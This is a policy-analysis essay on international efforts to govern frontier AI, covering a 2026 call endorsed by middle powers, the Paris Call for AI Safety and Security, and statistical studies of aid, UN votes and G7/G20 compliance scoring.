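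Some of Washington's closest technology partners endorsed the call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates endorsed both the call and November's San Francisco Declaration, which Britain, Japan, South Korea and India also endorsed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

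The British and Japanese governments said more in November, when President Macron held a video meeting on AI safety. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, a mild objection to common standards. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

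Britain also works with Norway, which helped write the call. On 12 November the two countries' AI and digital ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is not legally binding. They promised to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI and to seek "more complementary and interoperable" international governance, so Britain can hardly object to the call's general aim. It may be saving its efforts for a forum it will chair, or may not want its name on a public text without the United States. The second explanation is plausible because Britain endorsed and refused the same declarations as the United States at the four AI summits.

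In practice, at least, France's absence lasted only until November, when the country produced its own text citing the call as part of the groundwork.

### What middle powers could do together

Most endorsers are middle powers that buy frontier AI from abroad. Uppsala University (2026) describes an unpleasant choice for such countries. If they adopt foreign systems, the states that control those systems can restrict the service or hold back the best capabilities. If they limit their use of AI to avoid this, they risk falling irreversibly behind economically and militarily.

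Acting together might improve their position because a company can spread the cost of meeting one safety standard over many markets. Suppose a company earns 100 a year, including 2 from each of ten countries, and a safety test costs 5 however many countries require it. If one country refuses to admit untested models, the company is better off leaving, since it loses 2 instead of 5. If all ten refuse together, leaving costs 20, so the company runs the test. (These numbers are invented.)

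The test may, however, cost the company far more than its price. If testing delays the worldwide release and lets a rival get ahead, bringing the total cost to 25, the company will give up all ten markets. It could also release the model at home first and test it later for those markets. That would protect customers there from a faulty product, but it would not prevent an accident in a Californian laboratory from reaching computers in Oslo.

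The European Union has the best claim to this kind of leverage. Its AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so the call adds fairly little for the eight EU members on the launch list. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments have lost control of the companies rather than of the technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking.

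Chip-making equipment probably gives the Dutch and German governments less leverage than it seems to. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German optics, so the two governments could in principle threaten to stop sales. But chip factories would keep running the machines they already have, and AI companies might not notice a shortage for a year or more, whereas an American company can cut off its foreign users in a day. ASML also uses American parts, which gives Washington a say over its exports. Much of the rest of the supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which were not on the launch list.

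Talent is harder still to use, because a government can't order its researchers to stay at home, though it can pay them to test models or build new ones. The Uppsala proposal calls for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. This would give the group its own models to fall back on, and might make it pivotal in Underdal's sense, meaning that an agreement on frontier AI couldn't work without it. It would also be very expensive, and adding another developer to the race could increase the pressure to hurry that worried the leaders.

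The endorsers probably can't make an unwilling American or Chinese company slow down, but they can affect what it has to do to sell to them. They can also carry out some of the requests without the developer's help. A government whose hospitals or power companies are attacked by an AI system can report the attack to the others whatever the developer says. If the Hugging Face attack had hit a Norwegian company, Norway could have warned 19 other governments the same day, provided they had already agreed on whom to contact.

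### How Washington and Beijing responded

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have commented publicly on the call. The same week as the call, they announced their own dialogue on AI. At the end of September, six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal enforcement. Washington therefore accepted that frontier AI needs some safeguards, but it preferred to arrange them with Beijing and with its own companies rather than through the UN.

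UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and repeated the call's request that members explore a new institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). On the same day, the UN's scientific panel, whose appointment the United States had voted against, published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks of losing human control.

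### Six governments and ten companies in Paris

The main follow-up came on 9 November, when Macron's meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part. None of them signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France were already on the September list.

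The Paris Call is more specific than the September text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists its commitments. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit independent evaluators, and have a way to shut down their models. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

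Only six governments signed this stricter text, compared with 20 at the September launch, roughly what we would expect from the five-state illustration. But the Paris meeting took place less than a month before December, and the leaders of many September endorsers did not attend, so the shortfall may partly reflect who was there.

France won the support of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, whereas the September call had no company support. American companies accepted a text that their own government had not, which weakens the argument that frontier AI developers can ignore middle powers. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord but not this text. The companies that did sign may have found it easy, because several had made similar voluntary promises in Seoul.

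The French announcement sets no timetable for the promises and no penalties for breaking them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text has no means of enforcement. The published versions also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results on "risk management and verification", while the Canadian version mentions only risk management. This may be an editing slip, but verification is the part of the September call that would be hardest to carry out without American and Chinese cooperation.

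National follow-up has barely begun. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that Norway was working on an AI safety strategy in October. The September endorsers set no date for another meeting or for a decision on the institution, so they have nothing like the Belgrade clause to keep the process going. Burnham's plan for the G20 in 2027 would at least put the subject before the United States and China, in a forum that normally needs the consent of both.

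## What measurements show about dependence, votes and compliance

Estonia and Latvia were not on the A Coruña list in February 2026 but joined the call that September. Their reasons are unknown, and a few such cases can't show how much dependence matters. Statistical studies compare thousands of decisions, but the best-known ones cover aid, trade and UN votes rather than AI declarations. They are therefore better evidence of whether pressure works at all than of how much it affects AI declarations.

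### American aid and General Assembly votes

The US government watches how other countries vote at the UN. In 2000 the State Department wrote that a country's behaviour there was "always relevant to its bilateral relationship with the United States". Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, tested whether American aid changed how countries voted, using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. For each country and year, they calculated the share of votes that matched the US vote and checked whether that share rose with aid.

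They also separated kinds of aid. A government can spend general budget support more or less as it likes, so it should value that money more than a grant for a particular road. If aid buys votes, budget support should buy more of them.

Washington may give more aid to countries that already agree with it. To account for this, the researchers compared each country with itself over time and used aid from the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden as an "instrument", a stand-in for the part of American aid that is unrelated to votes. These four donors don't seem to reward UN votes, but they tend to favour the same recipients as the United States. If agreement with Washington rises with the part of American aid that follows these donors' aid, votes probably didn't cause the aid.

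With this method, programme aid (mainly budget support, food aid and debt relief) raised agreement with the United States, while project aid had no clear effect. The effect was small. A 1% increase in programme aid raised agreement by about 0.03%, so a country that sided with the United States on 30 votes in 100 would side with it on about 31 if its programme aid doubled. On votes the State Department called important, budget support and untied grants had more than twice their usual effect. Dreher and colleagues found no similar pattern for the other G7 donors.

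American aid probably has a small effect on some UN votes, and a larger one when the US government cares about the result. The estimates are less reliable because the instrument, aid from the four smaller donors, predicts American aid rather poorly. Earlier studies also disagreed, and several found no effect of aid on votes. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General* (2020) traces the argument that aid buys votes back to work from 1964 that linked American aid to votes on admitting Communist China.

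### What a Security Council seat is worth

Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve for two years and can't immediately run again. This is useful to researchers because a country's vote suddenly becomes valuable and then loses that value on a fixed date. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this rotation in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* to study American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, with a sample of 5,425 country-years.

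Their basic equation is

ln(aid) = *β* × (1 if the country is on the Council, otherwise 0) + controls

where the controls absorb each country's usual level of aid, worldwide changes from year to year and regional trends. They estimated *β* at 0.466. Since e^0.466 is about 1.59, a seat went with 59% more American aid. That result is significant only at the 10% level, which is a fairly lenient standard.

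The timing of the aid is more convincing evidence than the average increase. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the year of the election and during the term, and returned roughly to its old level afterwards. Kuziemko and Werker also ranked years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Security Council. Members got essentially no extra aid in the years with the fewest mentions, but their aid rose by nearly 170% in the years with the most (about 110% in a smaller sample that adjusts for income per person). Cameroon and Angola could hardly have planned years ahead to be on the Council when the United States was seeking support for invading Iraq.

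The study measures what members received but not how they voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* fills part of this gap with data on Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. It finds that American allies that voted with the United States got more bilateral aid, while less friendly countries that did so got loans from the International Monetary Fund, which American voters were less likely to notice. The United States also punished Yemen by withdrawing aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

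One government's support for an AI declaration is rarely this valuable. Once a summit host has 91 endorsers, another is worth very little. But when adoption requires consensus, a great power may gain a lot by paying a single member to object. If the Security Council results also apply here, payments will probably go to an ASEAN chair or a reluctant member during a difficult negotiation, rather than to a long list of signatories.

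### Trade with China

China's influence is harder to measure this way because trade grows gradually, and there is no election date before and after which to compare countries' behavior. Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) studied China's trade with Africa and Latin America between 1992 and 2006 and found that countries' foreign policies moved closer to China's as they traded more with it. According to The Journalist's Resource, this contradicts some earlier work, including a 2006 study by Robert Ross, who thought economic ties alone did not bring East Asian governments into line with Beijing.

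Perhaps both are right about their own regions. East Asian governments have Chinese forces nearby and often an American alliance, so they have more reason than West African governments to weigh trade against security.

Chinese money may also follow political alignment rather than cause it. In 2007 Costa Rica switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, and China then built it a 35,000-seat stadium costing $100 million. A researcher who compared only Chinese money with Costa Rican policy might conclude that the stadium had caused the switch. Global Americans' *Latin America between the eagle and the dragon*, on Chinese trade and investment in the region from 2003 to 2014, suggests that Beijing may have had a more consistent strategy to check American influence than many had thought. If China sends money to governments that are already drifting away from Washington, trade will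 appear to influence their policies more than it does.

### When the agenda moves and the country doesn't

All these studies need a measure of what a government wants. The simplest is how often it votes with a great power, but that number can change even if the government still wants the same things.

Suppose the United States opposes all General Assembly resolutions on disarmament and on press restrictions, while another country always supports the disarmament resolutions and always opposes the press restrictions. In the first year there are eight votes on disarmament and two on the press, so the country agrees with the United States 20% of the time. In the second year there are four and six, so it agrees 60% of the time. Only the agenda has changed, but the country appears to have moved sharply towards the United States.

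Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, offer a way around this. They place every state on a single line that runs from opposition to support for the American-led liberal order, and estimate each state's position, its "ideal point", for the years from 1946 to 2012. Each resolution has two cut points on the line. For a text that Washington opposes, states below the lower cut point tend to vote yes, those between the two tend to abstain, and those above the upper one tend to vote no. In symbols, a state at position *θ* has a leaning of

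*z* = *β* × *θ* + error

where *β* measures how strongly the resolution divides states along this line. The state votes yes, abstains or votes no depending on where *z* falls relative to the cut points. The error term allows for votes that a state's general outlook doesn't explain.

A change in a country's votes could mean that either the country's position or the resolutions changed, and cut points alone can't separate the two. But the General Assembly votes on many nearly identical texts year after year. Bailey and colleagues hold some of these resolutions fixed and compare countries against them. In the example, the country votes the same way on each repeated text, so its estimated position stays the same.

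This also helps when the great power changes its position. A government that voted for both general resolutions on military AI agreed with the United States in 2024 and disagreed with it in 2025, although only the United States had changed its vote. Measured by a similarity score, this government would appear to be drifting away from the United States.

A single line is still a crude description of AI politics, and Europe's procedural objections to Russia's text on the scientific panel could show up in the model as closeness to Washington. Researchers also often drop absences, which treats governments that stay away deliberately the same as those that have lost their vote because they owe the UN money. There are too few recorded votes on AI to estimate governments' positions on it separately.

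Texts adopted by consensus produce no votes to analyse. The UN Security Council has few contested votes, so Bailey, Lee and Voeten, in *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches*, estimate governments' positions from what they say there. Researchers could do the same with statements at AI summits and in the UN's Global Dialogue. However, diplomats choose their words knowing that a great power is listening, so their speeches may reflect the same pressure that researchers want to measure.

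### What Southeast Asian elites would choose

Each year the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research body in Singapore, asks officials, academics, business people and others in ASEAN countries which power the region should choose if it had to align with one. In 2023, 61% chose the United States. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, and in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States.

Southeast Asia's reliance on Chinese trade and American chips can't have reversed twice in two years, so these answers must also depend on other things, such as the war in Gaza or opinions of the US president. The regional average also hides large differences between countries. Respondents in the Philippines have leaned heavily towards the United States and those in Malaysia towards China, though both countries do a lot of business with each power.

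Survey respondents had to choose between China and the United States, a choice most of these governments work hard to avoid. Someone who picks China might still advise a minister to sign both sides' texts, or neither. The respondents also don't make the decision, and they risk nothing by answering. The survey is better evidence that opinion is divided than of who will endorse a declaration.

### How researchers score promises

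Endorsing a text is one thing and carrying it out is another. The most systematic evidence on the second comes from the University of Toronto, where volunteers have scored the promises of G7 leaders since 1996 and later added the G20. They give each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They then average the scores and convert them into a percentage:

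*P* = 50 × (*S* + 1)

where *S* is the average score. An average of 0 therefore becomes 50%, which sounds better than "everyone did some of it".

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, cover 20 of the 148 commitments that G7 leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Two are about AI. On helping small firms adopt it, six members scored +1 while Japan and the United States scored 0, so the average is 0.75 and the percentage 88%. A promise to use AI in energy systems and supply chains also got 88%. The average for all 20 commitments was 80%.

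Older results are similar. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports average compliance of 92% for four AI commitments made between 2018 and 2023, compared with 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects since the summits began. Kirton concludes that what G7 leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home".

The scores cover only four of the 57 commitments on AI that G7 leaders made between 2018 and 2024, or about 7%, which is thin support for that conclusion. The result also depends on how broadly the subject is defined. G7 Research Group's *G7 France* gives average compliance of 74% for 22 commitments on digital technology more widely, slightly below the overall average.

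*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) is less useful on AI because it assesses 13 of 174 commitments, none of them about AI. The closest commitment, on the transparency and responsibility of digital platforms, scored 79% for compliance. China got full marks, although its idea of a responsible platform differs a good deal from Europe's. The commitment applies "in line with relevant policies and applicable legal frameworks", so each government could meet it under its own rules.

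### Easy promises get good marks

The wording of the AI commitments explains much of their success. In 2019 G7 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and share research results, and they scored 100% for compliance. In 2021 they promised to "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to AI before a summit in Paris, and scored 94%. The lowest of the four scores, 75%, was for a 2018 promise to promote retraining for people at risk of losing out, which takes money and several years. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued, high compliance may only mean that governments chose commitments that were easy to keep.

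In 2025, leaders said they would develop a roadmap for "standards-based markets" in critical minerals, with minimum criteria. No member scored full marks, three scored −1, and the average was 31%, the lowest of the 20 commitments. It is easy to check whether a roadmap with criteria exists, whereas nearly any new programme for small firms will count as supporting AI adoption.

But vague wording doesn't guarantee compliance. The United States scored −1 on the leaders' declaration that they were "resolute in exploring all options" to put pressure on Russia, even though that commitment sounds impossible to break.

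Even a real programme may not show that the summit changed anything. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* lists "existing and planned" investments by G7 members under the roadmap's promises, including 174 million dollars over three years from Canada. The Toronto researchers count only what governments do after a summit, but presumably this can include programmes already planned before it. To measure depth, someone would have to estimate what Canada would have spent without the summit.

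The selection of commitments raises the scores further. For the G20, the researchers prefer promises with measurable results that members can at least partly carry out within a year. This suits an annual report, but it tends to leave out promises that are slow, expensive or hard to observe, and a commitment to restrain frontier AI would probably be all three.

The compliance scores have hardly covered frontier safety. G7 leaders mostly didn't discuss the governance of leading AI models in 2025, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025). Kirton counts 21 of the 24 AI commitments from 2018 as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the 2025 statement on AI. Donald Trump was the American president both times, so a change of president can't explain this shift by itself. Compliance stayed high while the G7 made far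 fewer commitments about risk.

The United States scored 27% for compliance with the G20's Rio commitments, the lowest of any member, while China scored 77%. On the G7's Kananaskis commitments, the United States scored 73%. President Biden had agreed to the Rio text two months before he left office, and President Trump's administration then scored −1 on eight of the 13 commitments, including disaster prevention, biodiversity and health. Trump agreed to the Kananaskis commitments himself. The two sets cover different subjects, so the comparison isn't exact, but the United States seems to have mostly kept promises that suited the government in office.

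### Why signatures can hide pressure

Governments that depend on a power often share its interests. Poland relies on American troops because it fears Russia, and it might vote with Washington on Russian proposals even if there were no American troops in Europe. Dreher and colleagues found that more democratic countries agreed more often with the United States and with every other G7 member, whatever aid they received. A simple comparison of dependent and independent governments will therefore exaggerate the effect of pressure, because some of this agreement would exist without it.

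Softened texts cause the opposite error. Suppose five of ten governments depend on a great power that dislikes strict AI rules. If the host proposed a text with a strictness of 6, all five independent governments would sign but only one of the dependent ones would, a gap of 80 percentage points. The host expects this and publishes a text with a strictness of 2 instead. The great power no longer objects, and all ten governments sign. A researcher who has only the final list of signatories finds no difference between the two groups and reports that dependence doesn't matter, even though it led the host to cut the text's strictness by two-thirds.

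New Delhi may be an example of this, because the paragraphs cut from the declaration are better evidence of pressure than its long list of endorsers. India had its own reasons for the cuts, though. Compliance scores also miss such cuts, because researchers can score only the promises left in the final text.

### What data on AI declarations would help

Dated drafts would help researchers most, especially if they recorded which government asked for each change. The drafts that the Council of the EU circulated for Paris and New Delhi came too late in the negotiations to show this. Hosts could also publish lists of who was invited and who attended, so that researchers could distinguish governments that refused to sign from those that were absent. Hosts are unlikely to release either soon because they promise delegations some privacy, but archives may open in a few decades, as they did for the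 Helsinki process.

Researchers can look for sudden changes in dependence. The American chip rule of November 2026 singled out Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Suppose, using invented figures, that these five endorsed 80% of the texts Washington dislikes before the rule and 60% afterwards, while similar countries outside the rule went from 80% to 75%. The rule's estimated effect would be the difference between the two changes, a fall of 15 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is doubtful here because Washington didn't choose the five at random.

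Support for the UN resolution on military AI rose after the United States turned against it, so it is unlikely that many dependent governments follow Washington automatically. They might have voted differently on a stricter text.

The number of governments sets a limit that better methods can't remove. If 90 dependent governments endorse a declaration at a rate of 70% and 90 others at a rate of 80%, the standard error of the difference is

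√(0.7 × 0.3 / 90 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 90) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. So even a declaration open to nearly the whole UN could miss a fairly large effect, and the military AI texts have about 50 endorsers. Combining several declarations helps less than it seems to, because a government that signs one is likely to sign the next for the same reasons.

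A survey experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could show officials the same draft declaration, tell a randomly chosen half that the United States or China opposes it, and ask everyone whether their government should sign. Shared interests couldn't explain a difference between the halves because officials would be assigned at random, and nobody could soften the text first. But the officials would be advising on an imaginary declaration, with no export licence at stake.
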